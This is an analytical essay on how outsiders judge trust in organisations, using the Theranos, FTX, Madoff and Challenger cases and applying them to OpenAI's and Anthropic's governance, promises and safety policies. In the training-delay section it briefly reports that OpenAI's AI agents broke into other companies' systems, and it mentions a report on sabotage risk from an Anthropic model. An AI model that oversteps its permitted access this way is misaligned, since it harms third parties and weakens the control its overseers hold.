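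According to *Bad Blood*, a book by the journalist John Carreyrou, an earlier Theranos board learned in 2008 that Holmes's revenue forecasts were exaggerated and decided to replace her as chief executive. When the directors called her in to tell her, she talked them out of it over about two hours. She later held shares with so many votes that she could outvote all other shareholders combined. She gave up that control only in 2018, to settle the SEC's charges.

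### What investors in Theranos checked

The family of Betsy DeVos, a former education secretary, invested $100 million in Theranos. Lisa Peterson, who handled the investment, testified that she had not hired outside experts to examine the technology. Investors believed that Holmes was choosing a small group of wealthy families, and Peterson worried that Holmes would not let the family invest if they probed too much.

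Theranos had also given investors and business partners a report that praised its technology and carried the logo of the drug company Pfizer. Holmes admitted at trial that she had added the logo herself. Pfizer's own reviewer had been unimpressed by Theranos and advised against working with it, so a phone call to Pfizer could have exposed the problem.

Google's venture capital arm checked Theranos's product without having to decide whether Holmes was honest. It sent an employee to have a Theranos test at a Walgreens pharmacy, where staff wanted to take blood from a vein in the arm instead of a fingertip. The firm did not invest.

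Some claims were harder to check from outside. Theranos told investors that it would earn more than $100 million in 2014, but its revenue that year was a little over $100,000. An investor could have asked to see the contracts behind the forecast, but Theranos had forged a logo and might have forged the contracts too.

### The adviser Walgreens hired

Walgreens planned to put Theranos testing in its pharmacies, and in 2010 it hired Kevin Hunter, a laboratory consultant, to help assess the company. According to *Bad Blood*, Hunter visited Theranos with Walgreens executives and asked to see the laboratory, but Holmes put him off. He also asked Theranos to test his blood so that he could compare the result with one from Stanford's hospital, but it didn't. He then proposed a study comparing results for 50 patients.

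Hunter kept asking awkward questions on calls between the companies, until Holmes and Balwani asked Walgreens to leave him out and Walgreens agreed. A Walgreens executive told Hunter that the company could not risk losing the deal to CVS, its main rival, and then finding out that the technology was real.

Walgreens had a letter from Johns Hopkins University, whose scientists had reviewed material from Theranos at a meeting and described the technology as sound. But the letter said the review was not an endorsement, and Hopkins never got a machine to test, although one of its scientists had asked for one. Walgreens went ahead with Theranos in 2013, put in $140 million and later sued to get it back.

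The executives were influenced by more than charm, because they were also worried about a competitor. They had hired the right person to ask the right questions, but they made the mistake of letting Theranos decide which ones to answer. If an AI company won't let an outside assessor run a particular test, the refusal deserves more attention than the friendliness of the people who explain it.

### George Shultz and his grandson

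Tyler Shultz, George's grandson, joined Theranos after studying biology at Stanford. He found that its machine gave different results for the same blood and often failed quality checks, and that the company left inconvenient results out of its calculations. He took his concerns to Holmes, got a scathing reply from Balwani, and resigned in April 2014 after about eight months.

Tyler also told his grandfather, George Shultz, who had met Holmes in 2011 and grown fond of her. By Tyler's account, George said that Theranos could not convince him Tyler was stupid, but had convinced him Tyler was wrong. When Tyler later spoke to a reporter, Theranos's lawyers confronted him at his grandfather's house, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on legal fees.

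Shultz was hearing contradictory accounts from two people he trusted, one of whom he had known since that person was born, so truth bias doesn't fully explain this. He could believe that both were honest, because a young employee could easily have misunderstood what he saw. Judging their character could not settle the disagreement, but comparing results from a few dozen blood samples, each split between Theranos and an ordinary laboratory, probably could have.

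George Shultz eventually praised the conduct of his grandson Tyler. At Holmes's sentencing, Shultz's son Alex, who is Tyler's father, said that she had played George Shultz "for the fool" (AM 920 The Answer, *Elizabeth Holmes fails to overturn her Theranos fraud conviction*).

### How the Theranos fraud came out

In February 2015 John Ioannidis, a medical researcher at Stanford, pointed out that Theranos had published almost nothing that other scientists could examine, which he could see just by searching the journals. That October Carreyrou began publishing a series of articles in the Wall Street Journal, based largely on what former employees had told him. Erika Cheung, who had worked in the laboratory with Tyler Shultz, wrote to the federal regulator, whose inspectors found problems that put patients in immediate danger.

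Rupert Murdoch controlled the Wall Street Journal and had invested about $125 million in Theranos. Holmes asked him to stop the Journal's first article about the company, and he said he would leave the decision to the editors. Because he did, the newspaper could expose a company he had misjudged.

Kingshuk Das, who took over the laboratory after the articles appeared, testified that the machine was "unsuitable for clinical use", as Courthouse News reports. Theranos cancelled two years of the machine's results and closed in 2018.

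A jury convicted Holmes in January 2022 on four counts of defrauding investors or conspiring to do so. It acquitted her on four counts concerning patients and could not agree on three others. Another jury convicted Balwani on all twelve counts he faced. Holmes was sentenced to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155, according to CBS News' *Appeals court upholds convictions of Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes*.

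In *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025), the appeals court upheld Holmes's and Balwani's convictions and sentences, along with an order to repay $452 million. The court amended its opinion that December but still affirmed the convictions (Nguyen, 2025, *Order and Amended Opinion*). The Supreme Court has since declined to hear Balwani's case, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*.

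Holmes asked the Trump administration in January 2026 to shorten her sentence (ABC News, *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence*, 2026). She is reportedly due to move to a halfway house in August 2027 (Faheid, *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year*, 2026).

### Sequoia's call with Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and the FTX exchange in 2019. Customers deposited money at FTX to trade, and Alameda secretly spent much of it. The venture capital firm Sequoia invested in FTX in 2021 and later commissioned an admiring profile of Bankman-Fried for its website. Fisher's *Sam Bankman-Fried Has a Savior Complex* (2022) gives an unusually frank account of how investors came to trust him.

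Michelle Bailhe, who worked on Sequoia's investment in FTX, spent months studying cryptocurrency exchanges and met every founder who would see her. She thought that some of FTX's rivals had problems with regulators. Bankman-Fried seemed different to her, partly because both his parents were lawyers, and she thought he would ask for permission before acting.

Partners at Sequoia Capital met Sam Bankman-Fried on a last-minute Zoom call on a Friday afternoon. When he described an app where people could do anything with their money, one partner typed "I LOVE THIS FOUNDER" into the chat. An FTX executive in the room with Bankman-Fried saw him playing a video game throughout the call. FTX raised $1 billion in that funding round.

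Adam Fisher, who wrote the profile, had interviewed founders for decades and had much longer to form an impression. He spent a week at FTX's offices in the Bahamas, mostly about ten feet from Bankman-Fried. He concluded that Bankman-Fried was as selfless as he claimed, and said he would trust Bankman-Fried with his own money. Fisher also met Nishad Singh, the head of engineering, who often wore a T-shirt with the words "compassionate to the core". Singh pleaded guilty to fraud five months after the profile appeared.

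But Fisher also recorded what Bankman-Fried told him about risk, which was more useful than Fisher's impression of him. Bankman-Fried said that he was *risk-neutral*, meaning that he saw no difference between a certain $50 and a 50% chance of $100, and that he applied this rule to his whole life. He had founded FTX although he gave it only a 20% chance of success. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, later testified that he had said he would be willing to flip a coin that might destroy the world if the other outcome made the world more than twice as good. It is worrying to leave someone who sincerely holds this view in charge of other people's deposits. Fisher had good evidence of how Bankman-Fried might behave, but treated it as a sign of his altruism.

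The profile appeared in September 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy seven weeks later. In *EA, FTX, and SBF*, Romer uses archived copies to trace how the profile disappeared from Sequoia's website that November. According to Hitt's *Back in the Doomsday Spirit*, Sequoia lost $150 million but maintained that it had run a "rigorous diligence process".

For an investor, this may not have been a terrible bet. Sequoia told its own backers that gains of about $7.5 billion elsewhere in the same fund outweighed the loss. Venture capitalists expect many of their companies to fail and can lose no more than they put in, so their confidence in a founder is weak reassurance for anyone else who would suffer if the company failed. For an AI company, that includes the public.

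### Warnings from people who had worked with him

Bankman-Fried also had an excellent reputation among effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, had met him in 2013 and persuaded him to earn a lot of money so he could give it away. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

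By then MacAskill had known Bankman-Fried for nine years, but other people had seen more of how he did business. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* reports that four Alameda executives confronted him in April 2018 and asked him to resign. They had prepared a document that accused him of misreporting numbers and resisting proper accounting, and predicted that he would lie for his own gain. He refused, and the executives left, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

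At least three people warned MacAskill about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019, according to TIME. Other leaders of the movement heard similar warnings. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* (2022) also reports that effective altruists were arguing about him in 2018. Some who heard the complaints treated them as a quarrel between colleagues. Bankman-Fried left the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2019, but in 2022 his charitable fund gave about $33 million to organisations connected to MacAskill. People who depended on that money had a strong reason to think well of him.

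This part of the story suggests that personal knowledge of someone can be good evidence if it covers the relevant behaviour. The former colleagues had watched Bankman-Fried handle money and report results, and they were right not to trust him. MacAskill had known him mostly as a friend and a donor.

The warnings looked less decisive at the time than they do now. None of the people who gave them foresaw a fraud on this scale or had evidence of a particular crime. They had all left before 2019, when prosecutors say the fraud began. They also disagreed about Bankman-Fried's character. One who quit in 2018 thought he was a bad chief executive but remembered him as fair about pay. That former colleague later argued for checks that happen by default, so that nobody has to decide when a bad feeling is strong enough to act on.

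Musk made one such check. Messages released in a lawsuit show that he asked a banker whether Bankman-Fried really had $3 billion readily available. After FTX collapsed, Musk said that Bankman-Fried had set off his "bs detector". The question is better evidence of good judgement than the later remark, because he asked it before the collapse.

### FTX's missing controls and its auditors

John Ray, who had managed the remains of the energy company Enron after its accounting fraud, took over FTX on the day it filed for bankruptcy. Six days later, he wrote in a sworn statement, the *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions* (2022), that he had never seen such a complete failure of corporate controls. Many of the group's companies had never held a board meeting. FTX had no accounting department of its own and no accurate list of its bank accounts. Supervisors approved payments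 by posting emojis in an online chat.

Investors could have discovered much of this by asking to see the minutes of a board meeting or to speak to the head of accounting. Chamath Palihapitiya, another venture capitalist, says he suggested FTX form a proper board, got a rude refusal and did not invest, though he said so only after the collapse. According to Ray, about 600 outside investors owned shares in the main exchange, and none held more than 2%. With stakes that small, each had little power to demand changes and could easily assume that somebody else had checked.

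The central deception was harder to find. FTX's software automatically closed the positions of customers whose losses grew too large, but Alameda was secretly exempt. FTX co-founder Gary Wang testified that Bankman-Fried had told him to write special privileges for Alameda into the code. Ellison testified that she had prepared seven versions of Alameda's balance sheet so that Bankman-Fried could choose one to show a lender. Even a lender who ignored his charm and asked only for figures would therefore have received false ones.

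FTX also had auditors. Armanino approved the 2021 accounts of its American business, and Prager Metis approved those of the main exchange. Ray warned the court not to rely on either set. He could not find audited accounts for Alameda, which traded on Bankman-Fried's exchange and was 90% owned by him. The SEC later accused Prager Metis of negligence in its FTX audits, and the firm settled without admitting fault. An investor who saw that FTX had passed an audit needed to ask which companies the audit covered and whether the auditors had examined the dealings between FTX and Alameda.

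Ray also thought that many employees, including some senior executives, had not known about the missing money. They lost savings and reputations when FTX collapsed. A visitor could have correctly judged these employees honest without learning anything about whether customers' deposits were safe.

### Where the FTX case stands

Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to the judge who sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison. Three appeal judges upheld the verdict and an $11 billion forfeiture order on 12 June 2026, finding that he had reassured customers in public while spending their money (Neumeister, 2026, *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction*). He had claimed that he could have repaid everyone, but the court held that this made no difference, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's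 25-Year Fraud Conviction*. He applied for a presidential pardon the same week, as ABC News reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

### Madoff and the man who checked his returns

Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, ran an investment fund that paid earlier clients with new clients' money. Clients' account statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist. Many clients trusted him because they knew him or had friends who did.

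Harry Markopolos, a portfolio manager in Boston, began to suspect Madoff around 2000, when his employer asked him to design a product with similar returns. Madoff claimed to buy shares in large companies and limit his losses with options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price. A fund like that should still do badly when the market falls sharply. But Madoff's reported returns rose almost in a straight line, with only seven small monthly losses in fourteen and a half years. Markopolos also calculated that the strategy would need more options than existed on the exchange. He could see from the figures that they were impossible, without having to judge Madoff's character.

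Harry Markopolos sent his analysis of Madoff's fund to the SEC several times from 2000 onwards. Its staff investigated, but spent much of their time questioning Madoff, whom one examiner remembered as a captivating storyteller. In 2006 Madoff gave them his account number at the clearing house that holds shares for brokers and assumed they would catch him as soon as they checked it, but they never did. The SEC's inspector general later found that the staff had not confirmed Madoff's trades with any independent party. The fraud ended in December 2008, when clients wanted back more money than he had.

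### The trouble with learning from famous failures

People study Theranos, FTX and Madoff because they ended in disaster. Plenty of founders have charmed investors and then built honest companies, but people rarely investigate why those investors trusted them. To tell whether a founder's charm is a warning sign, we would need to compare how common it is among honest and dishonest founders.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 start-ups are frauds. The numbers below are invented, but they show what the famous cases leave out.

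| What outsiders observe | Frauds (of 10) | Honest companies (of 990) | Share of these companies that are frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The founder impresses investors | 9 | 693 | 1.3% |
| The company refuses a technical check | 8 | 99 | 7.5% |

In this example, impressive founders are hardly more likely than anyone else to be frauds. Someone who read only about the frauds might still decide that impressive founders are dangerous, because nine in ten of those cases involved one. A refused check is much better evidence, since it raises the chance of fraud from 1% to 7.5%. Most companies that refuse are still honest and may only be protecting trade secrets, so the sensible response is to insist on some other check.

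Hindsight also changes how the details look. Sequoia's profile presented Bankman-Fried's habit of playing video games as a sign of genius. After the collapse, the same habit, which could have fitted either story, looked like contempt for his investors.

The sceptics are a selected group as well. Markopolos is famous because he was right about Madoff, but analysis of published figures can produce exaggerated alarms too. In 2019 he accused General Electric of hiding $38 billion in losses and called it a bigger fraud than Enron. The company denied this and did not collapse, though it later paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about its power and insurance businesses.

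### Safeguards that existed on paper

Theranos and FTX both had formal credentials, so their failures can't be explained by people relying on character instead of structure. Theranos had a distinguished board, a certified laboratory and a contract with a national pharmacy chain. FTX had two auditors, several licences and a famous investor. Some of these credentials came partly from personal trust, because each new backer was reassured by the earlier ones. For example, Peterson could cite Walgreens, and Walgreens could cite Johns Hopkins, which had never tested the machine.

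LedgerX, an American exchange that FTX had bought, shows what a stronger safeguard can do. It answered to the federal regulator for commodity trading. Ray said that Bankman-Fried and Wang controlled access to the digital assets of the group's main businesses, but not to those of LedgerX. LedgerX was still solvent when the rest collapsed, and it held about $303 million of the $564 million in cash that Ray's team had found so far. It had begun as a separate company, so its own managers may deserve some of the credit. But its ultimate owner also owned the businesses that failed, and the important difference seems to be that he could not get at LedgerX's money.

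When an AI company points to a safety board or an outside assessor, the equivalent question is what that board or assessor prevents the chief executive from doing.

### Fraud and sincere error

Holmes and Bankman-Fried deceived people, while many worries about AI companies involve staff who are sincere but mistaken. These cases are therefore weak evidence about how often AI executives lie.

A founder can sincerely believe in a company's mission and still be dishonest. Holmes may well have believed that her machine would eventually work, and a founder who believes this may lie about current results to keep the company alive until it does. Bankman-Fried, too, may have meant much of what he said about doing good. Someone who vouches for an AI executive's commitment to the mission has not ruled out this kind of dishonesty, and a strong commitment could even make it more tempting.

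Sincere mistakes can also be harder for outsiders to spot than fraud. Theranos had to keep Hunter out of its laboratory because he might have seen what was wrong. A company that believes in its own safety methods has no such reason to turn visitors away, so it can be open and friendly even if those methods are flawed. Its openness is still valuable if the visitors include people who can find the mistake.

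Theranos's claims were also easier to test than many claims about AI. Anyone with access to an ordinary laboratory could have compared its blood test results with Theranos's within days, but no comparable test exists for a claim about how a company's next model will behave.

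## How organisations drift while their members stay sincere

The leaders of Theranos and FTX lied. An organisation can also become dangerous while almost everyone in it tells the truth, if it gradually moves away from a stated purpose or safety standard without anyone deciding to abandon it. This is called *organisational drift*, and the best-known case is NASA in the years before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

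### The O-ring decisions before Challenger

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings at each joint kept hot gas from escaping, with the second ring as a backup. Engineers did not expect the gas to damage the rings at all. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it eroded one of them by 0.053 inches.

Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, blamed gaps in the putty that shielded the ring and changed how they applied it. In February 1984 they found more damage. Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and tests showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. Flights continued, and the engineers now expected occasional erosion within known limits.

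In January 1985, after the coldest shuttle launch up to then, engineers found soot behind one of the primary O-rings, a sign that gas had got past it. Thiokol suspected the cold but told NASA that the condition was "not desirable" but "acceptable". That April, gas burned through the primary ring in a joint near a nozzle and damaged the backup too. NASA responded with a formal constraint on launches, but Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, waived it for every flight that followed.

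The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process *normalisation of deviance* in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She repeatedly found the same sequence, in which engineers saw a sign of danger, officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, decided that the risk was acceptable, and launched. Each safe flight then became evidence in the next review, and engineers compared each new problem with the last one they had accepted instead of with the original design. Vaughan had expected to find misconduct, but the waivers she first took for rule-breaking by Mulloy were an official procedure, which he had followed.

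On the evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the joints on the January 1985 flight. Mulloy pointed out that gas had also leaked on a warm day. The engineers' evidence covered only the flights with damage. Including the undamaged flights would have shown that rings were damaged on all four launches below 65°F and on only three of the 20 warmer ones. Thiokol's managers asked to confer in private. One told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company withdrew its advice.

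Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, thought the earlier reasoning had been wrong from the start. NASA had claimed a safety factor of three because gas had eroded only a third of a ring's radius. Feynman replied that if a bridge is meant to carry a load without damage, and a beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor. The erosion showed that the engineers did not understand the joint, so they had no good reason to trust their limit.

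### Objections to Vaughan's account

Charles Perrow, another sociologist who studied accidents, thought Vaughan had let the managers off too lightly. "We miss a great deal when we substitute culture for power," he wrote in 1999. In his view, managers with a schedule to keep overruled engineers who knew better. The risk had clearly not become normal to Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who warned his superiors in a July 1985 memo that the joint could cause a catastrophe and loss of life.

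Other evidence fits Vaughan better. In an August 1985 briefing, Thiokol told NASA headquarters that the joint badly needed fixing but that it was safe to keep flying. Both accounts can be partly right, with drift explaining the years of accepted damage and power explaining what happened on the evening before the launch.

A harder problem is that people study Challenger, like Theranos and FTX, because it ended in disaster. NASA accepted many other faults on the shuttle that never hurt anyone. If Thiokol's limit had held, the company's tests would look like a sensible way to learn about a new machine. NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003 after foam hit its wing, and investigators found that the agency had grown used to foam strikes in much the same way. But this second case comes from the same agency, and people studied it for the same reason.

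The disagreement affects how much a visitor could have learned from meeting the staff. If Vaughan is right, a visitor in 1985 would have met sincere people who said the joint was safe enough, whereas if Perrow is right, the visitor might have learned the truth by asking Boisjoly about it. But Boisjoly's honesty would have been a poor guide to what NASA would do, because he could not stop a launch.

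### Cost, workload and the edge of safety

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, described a more general mechanism in a 1997 paper, *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*. He pictured people at work as moving around inside a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if they cross the first, the workload becomes unbearable if they cross the second, and accidents happen if they cross the third.

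To avoid bankruptcy, managers demand efficiency, and to avoid overload, staff look for easier ways to do things. Both pressures move work towards the limit of what is safe. People notice costs and tiredness every day, but they may not learn where that limit is until they cross it. Backup systems make this worse, because someone can skip one precaution without any visible effect while the others still work.

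The steps can be very small. If each of 40 decisions removes 3% of the remaining safety margin, only about 30% of the original margin is left at the end (0.97^40 ≈ 0.296), though everyone involved could truthfully say that they had never made a large cut.

Rasmussen's model gives no way to measure how close a real company is to the edge. It also doesn't imply that every company reaches it, because regulators, customers and worried staff can push back. But the pressures he described are easy to find at AI companies. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing its stock market listing in 2026 while boasting of a possible market of $30 trillion.

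Anthropic's own records show signs of workload pressure. The company originally promised to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months. In a log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that one round of tests in the first year finished three days late, which gave staff time to improve them. The company then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. The longer interval may well have produced better tests, but Rasmussen's model would also predict the extension. With only one change to go on, the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

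### Who leaves and who gets promoted

An organisation can change even if none of its members do. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that people join organisations that suit them, organisations choose people who fit, and those who don't fit tend to leave. Staff therefore become more alike over time.

Suppose half of a company's 100 staff would object to releasing a doubtful model. Each year 20% of the objectors and 10% of the others leave, and the company hires nobody. After five years, about 16 objectors and 30 others remain, so the objectors' share has fallen from 50% to about 36%. If the company also promotes people who get products out on time, the objectors' share of management will fall faster.

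Fast growth can have a larger effect. If 60 of a company's first 100 employees would stop work over a serious warning, but only 180 of the next 900 would, the share who would do so falls from 60% to 24%. A friend who knew the first 100 well could describe them accurately and still be badly wrong about the company.

OpenAI lost many of its most safety-minded people when Amodei and others left to start Anthropic, so selection made Anthropic's staff more safety-minded and OpenAI's less so. One participant in a forum argument about Anthropic thought that a plot to abandon safety would be hard to keep up there, because so many of its staff had already quit OpenAI in protest. That is a fair point, but it is less reassuring about drift, which nobody has to plan. People who have already moved once over safety may also find it painful to conclude that they have to move again.

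### OpenAI's non-profit

The best way to look for drift at an AI company is to compare what it promised with what it did and the reason it gave. OpenAI's founding announcement, in December 2015, described a non-profit that would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In March 2019, OpenAI created a company, still controlled by the non-profit, in which the first investors could earn up to 100 times their money. OpenAI said it would need billions of dollars, mostly for computing power.

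By December 2024 OpenAI was proposing to end the non-profit's control. It said it had to raise more money than it had ever imagined and that investors wanted ordinary shares. It dropped the proposal in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring it completed that October removed the cap on profits and left the non-profit with about 26% of the company and the power to appoint its directors.

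Each step had a plausible financial reason. This could have happened even if everyone involved was sincere in 2015. The non-profit's control is the part of the original promise that survived, probably because two public officials could have blocked the change.

OpenAI's retreat from openness looks similar but has a different explanation. OpenAI announced at its founding that it would strongly encourage staff to publish their work. Three weeks later, co-founder Ilya Sutskever emailed the others that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime. OpenAI published the email in 2024, during a dispute with Elon Musk. Someone who saw only the public record would have attributed the change to drift, but at least one founder had expected it from the beginning.

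### The 2023 board dispute

In June 2023 Altman said at a Bloomberg conference that no one person should be trusted with this technology, and that it was important that OpenAI's board could fire him. The board fired him on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and five days after his dismissal OpenAI agreed to bring him back. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

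A law firm reviewed the board's removal of Altman, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. According to the summary, the firm found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Helen Toner, one of the former directors, gave a different account that May. She said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. OpenAI did not publish the full review, so outsiders cannot tell which account is fairer.

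Altman had offered the power of OpenAI's board to dismiss him as a reason not to rely on his character. When the board did dismiss him, he returned in less than a week. The employees' letter calling for his return is weak evidence of his candour. Most signatories had never sat in a board meeting with him, and many stood to gain from a planned share sale that his removal had put in doubt.

### The computing power promised to Superalignment

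On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, led it. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That month, Fortune cited about half a dozen unnamed sources who said that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

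OpenAI's promise was vaguer than it sounded. The company had said it would provide the computing power over four years, but not how much the team would get each year, and 20% of what it had secured by July 2023 would soon be a small part of its total. A manager who refused one request could sincerely believe there was plenty of time to make up for it later. OpenAI never publicly announced that it was changing the promise or gave a reason, so this case looks more like drift than the company's restructuring does.

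### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards as models became more capable, and called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic committed to stop scaling up its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the next level. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a company statement from the same period, described this commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

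The pledge always had an exception for competitors. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, traces the exception through the versions.

| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Whenever it lacked the required safeguards | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe |
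| 2.0, October 2024 | Whenever it lacked the required safeguards | A rival has passed, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | If it has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards | No general pledge remains |

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The exception to this commitment was in a footnote. Williams and Freund think that many readers thought the pledge was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

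Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for dropping it. The danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. For instance, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high. Governments had acted slowly. One company might also be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if careful companies paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.

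Williams and Freund at first disliked the change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but later accepted much of it. They thought a company that had to pause at a threshold would have a reason to deny reaching it. They already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. The new version also kept the existing safeguards and requires regular reports on the risks of all released models and some internal ones. Mowshowitz was more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He agreed that the policy had led to better safeguards, but thought Anthropic was giving up on hard commitments and had already changed requirements when they became inconvenient.

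Some of the smaller changes support him. In the first version, Anthropic promised to define the fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. It activated the third in May 2025, and in February 2026 it still described the higher levels as largely undefined. In May 2025 it also narrowed the security standard for the third level so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

The timing of the February 2026 rewrite is also awkward. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher, Anthropic had to make a detailed case that it had controlled the risks. On 10 February, Anthropic said that its newest model had not reached that threshold, but that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out. Two weeks later, the new policy removed the threshold and the requirement. However, Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by that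 model without waiting for it to cross the threshold, and the new reports may cover much of the same material.

### The training delay of November 2026

Anthropic was still willing to slow down after it dropped the pledge, though simple drift should have made it less willing. On 30 November 2026, nine months after the pledge was dropped, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, into January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what its makers intend) and its protection against theft. No incident had forced the delay, whereas OpenAI had paused training that summer after its agents broke into other companies' systems (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*,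 2026).

Amodei had also explained why he changed his mind about slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He gave two new reasons for caution: the OpenAI break-ins and the speed at which AI was now helping to build better AI. Outsiders can check whether both happened, and both reasons go against his commercial interest in moving fast.

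The size of the sacrifice is less clear. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since the rest of Anthropic's research continues, though he thought this estimate was slightly too low. He expected a longer delay from another of Amodei's measures, a 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research. This could delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress.

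A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could tell the delay from an ordinary gap between training runs. Another answered that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. Months earlier, Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, had told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed pacing that outsiders could predict and verify.

The delay is decent evidence that Anthropic's leaders will give something up for safety even when no rule forces them to. It is weaker evidence that they would accept a longer pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would persuade the company.

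### The argument over Anthropic's trustworthiness

On 28 November 2025, before Anthropic dropped its pledge, Mikhail Samin published a post titled "Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy". He accused the company's leaders of misleading people, lobbying to weaken regulation, and taking contradictory positions that consistently shifted towards OpenAI's. He also accused them of breaking their founding promise. Samin said they gave early investors and staff the impression that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and later released leading models. He asked staff to consider whether the company deserved their trust and to press for stronger governance.

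Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, agreed that Samin's post contained evidence of shady behaviour worth collecting. But he thought it was written to lower trust in Anthropic rather than to work out what had happened. He argued that leaders sometimes need to change their minds, and that Samin had not considered how much of the gap between their words and actions came from that. He also asked whether "untrustworthy" meant worse than other AI companies, worse than companies in general, or worse than some standard that readers could examine. Ngo disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares, so he had no obvious financial reason to defend Anthropic.

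Samin replied that a system with many parts can still be untrustworthy as a whole, and asked Ngo which of his facts were wrong. Ngo named claims he could not assess, including one that Anthropic was as focused on selling products as OpenAI was. To judge that claim, he would want to know how each company divided its staff, computing power and executives' time.

Another participant thought that intentions didn't matter and that outsiders need to know whether the company will keep its commitments when it has reasons to break them. This seems right for anyone deciding how far to rely on a promise, since a promise protects nobody once it is dropped, even for honest reasons. Ngo's question still matters for predicting what the company will do next. Leaders who dropped a promise because of evidence may return to it if the evidence changes, while leaders who never meant it probably won't.

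An Anthropic employee in the discussion said that some of Samin's sources had lied about the company, and that a lot of non-public information pointed the other way. The employee also said that Anthropic had tried to replace a strong version of a California safety bill, which could not become law, with a weaker one that could. Readers could not check the private information and had to rely on the employee's word.

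The most useful comment came from someone who worried more than Anthropic's leaders did about AI systems turning against their makers. The commenter expected the leaders to keep building more powerful models when the evidence of danger was ambiguous, and pointed out that this had nothing to do with their honesty. Their position would be much like that of NASA's managers on the evening before the Challenger launch.

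### A sincere insider's reasons for joining

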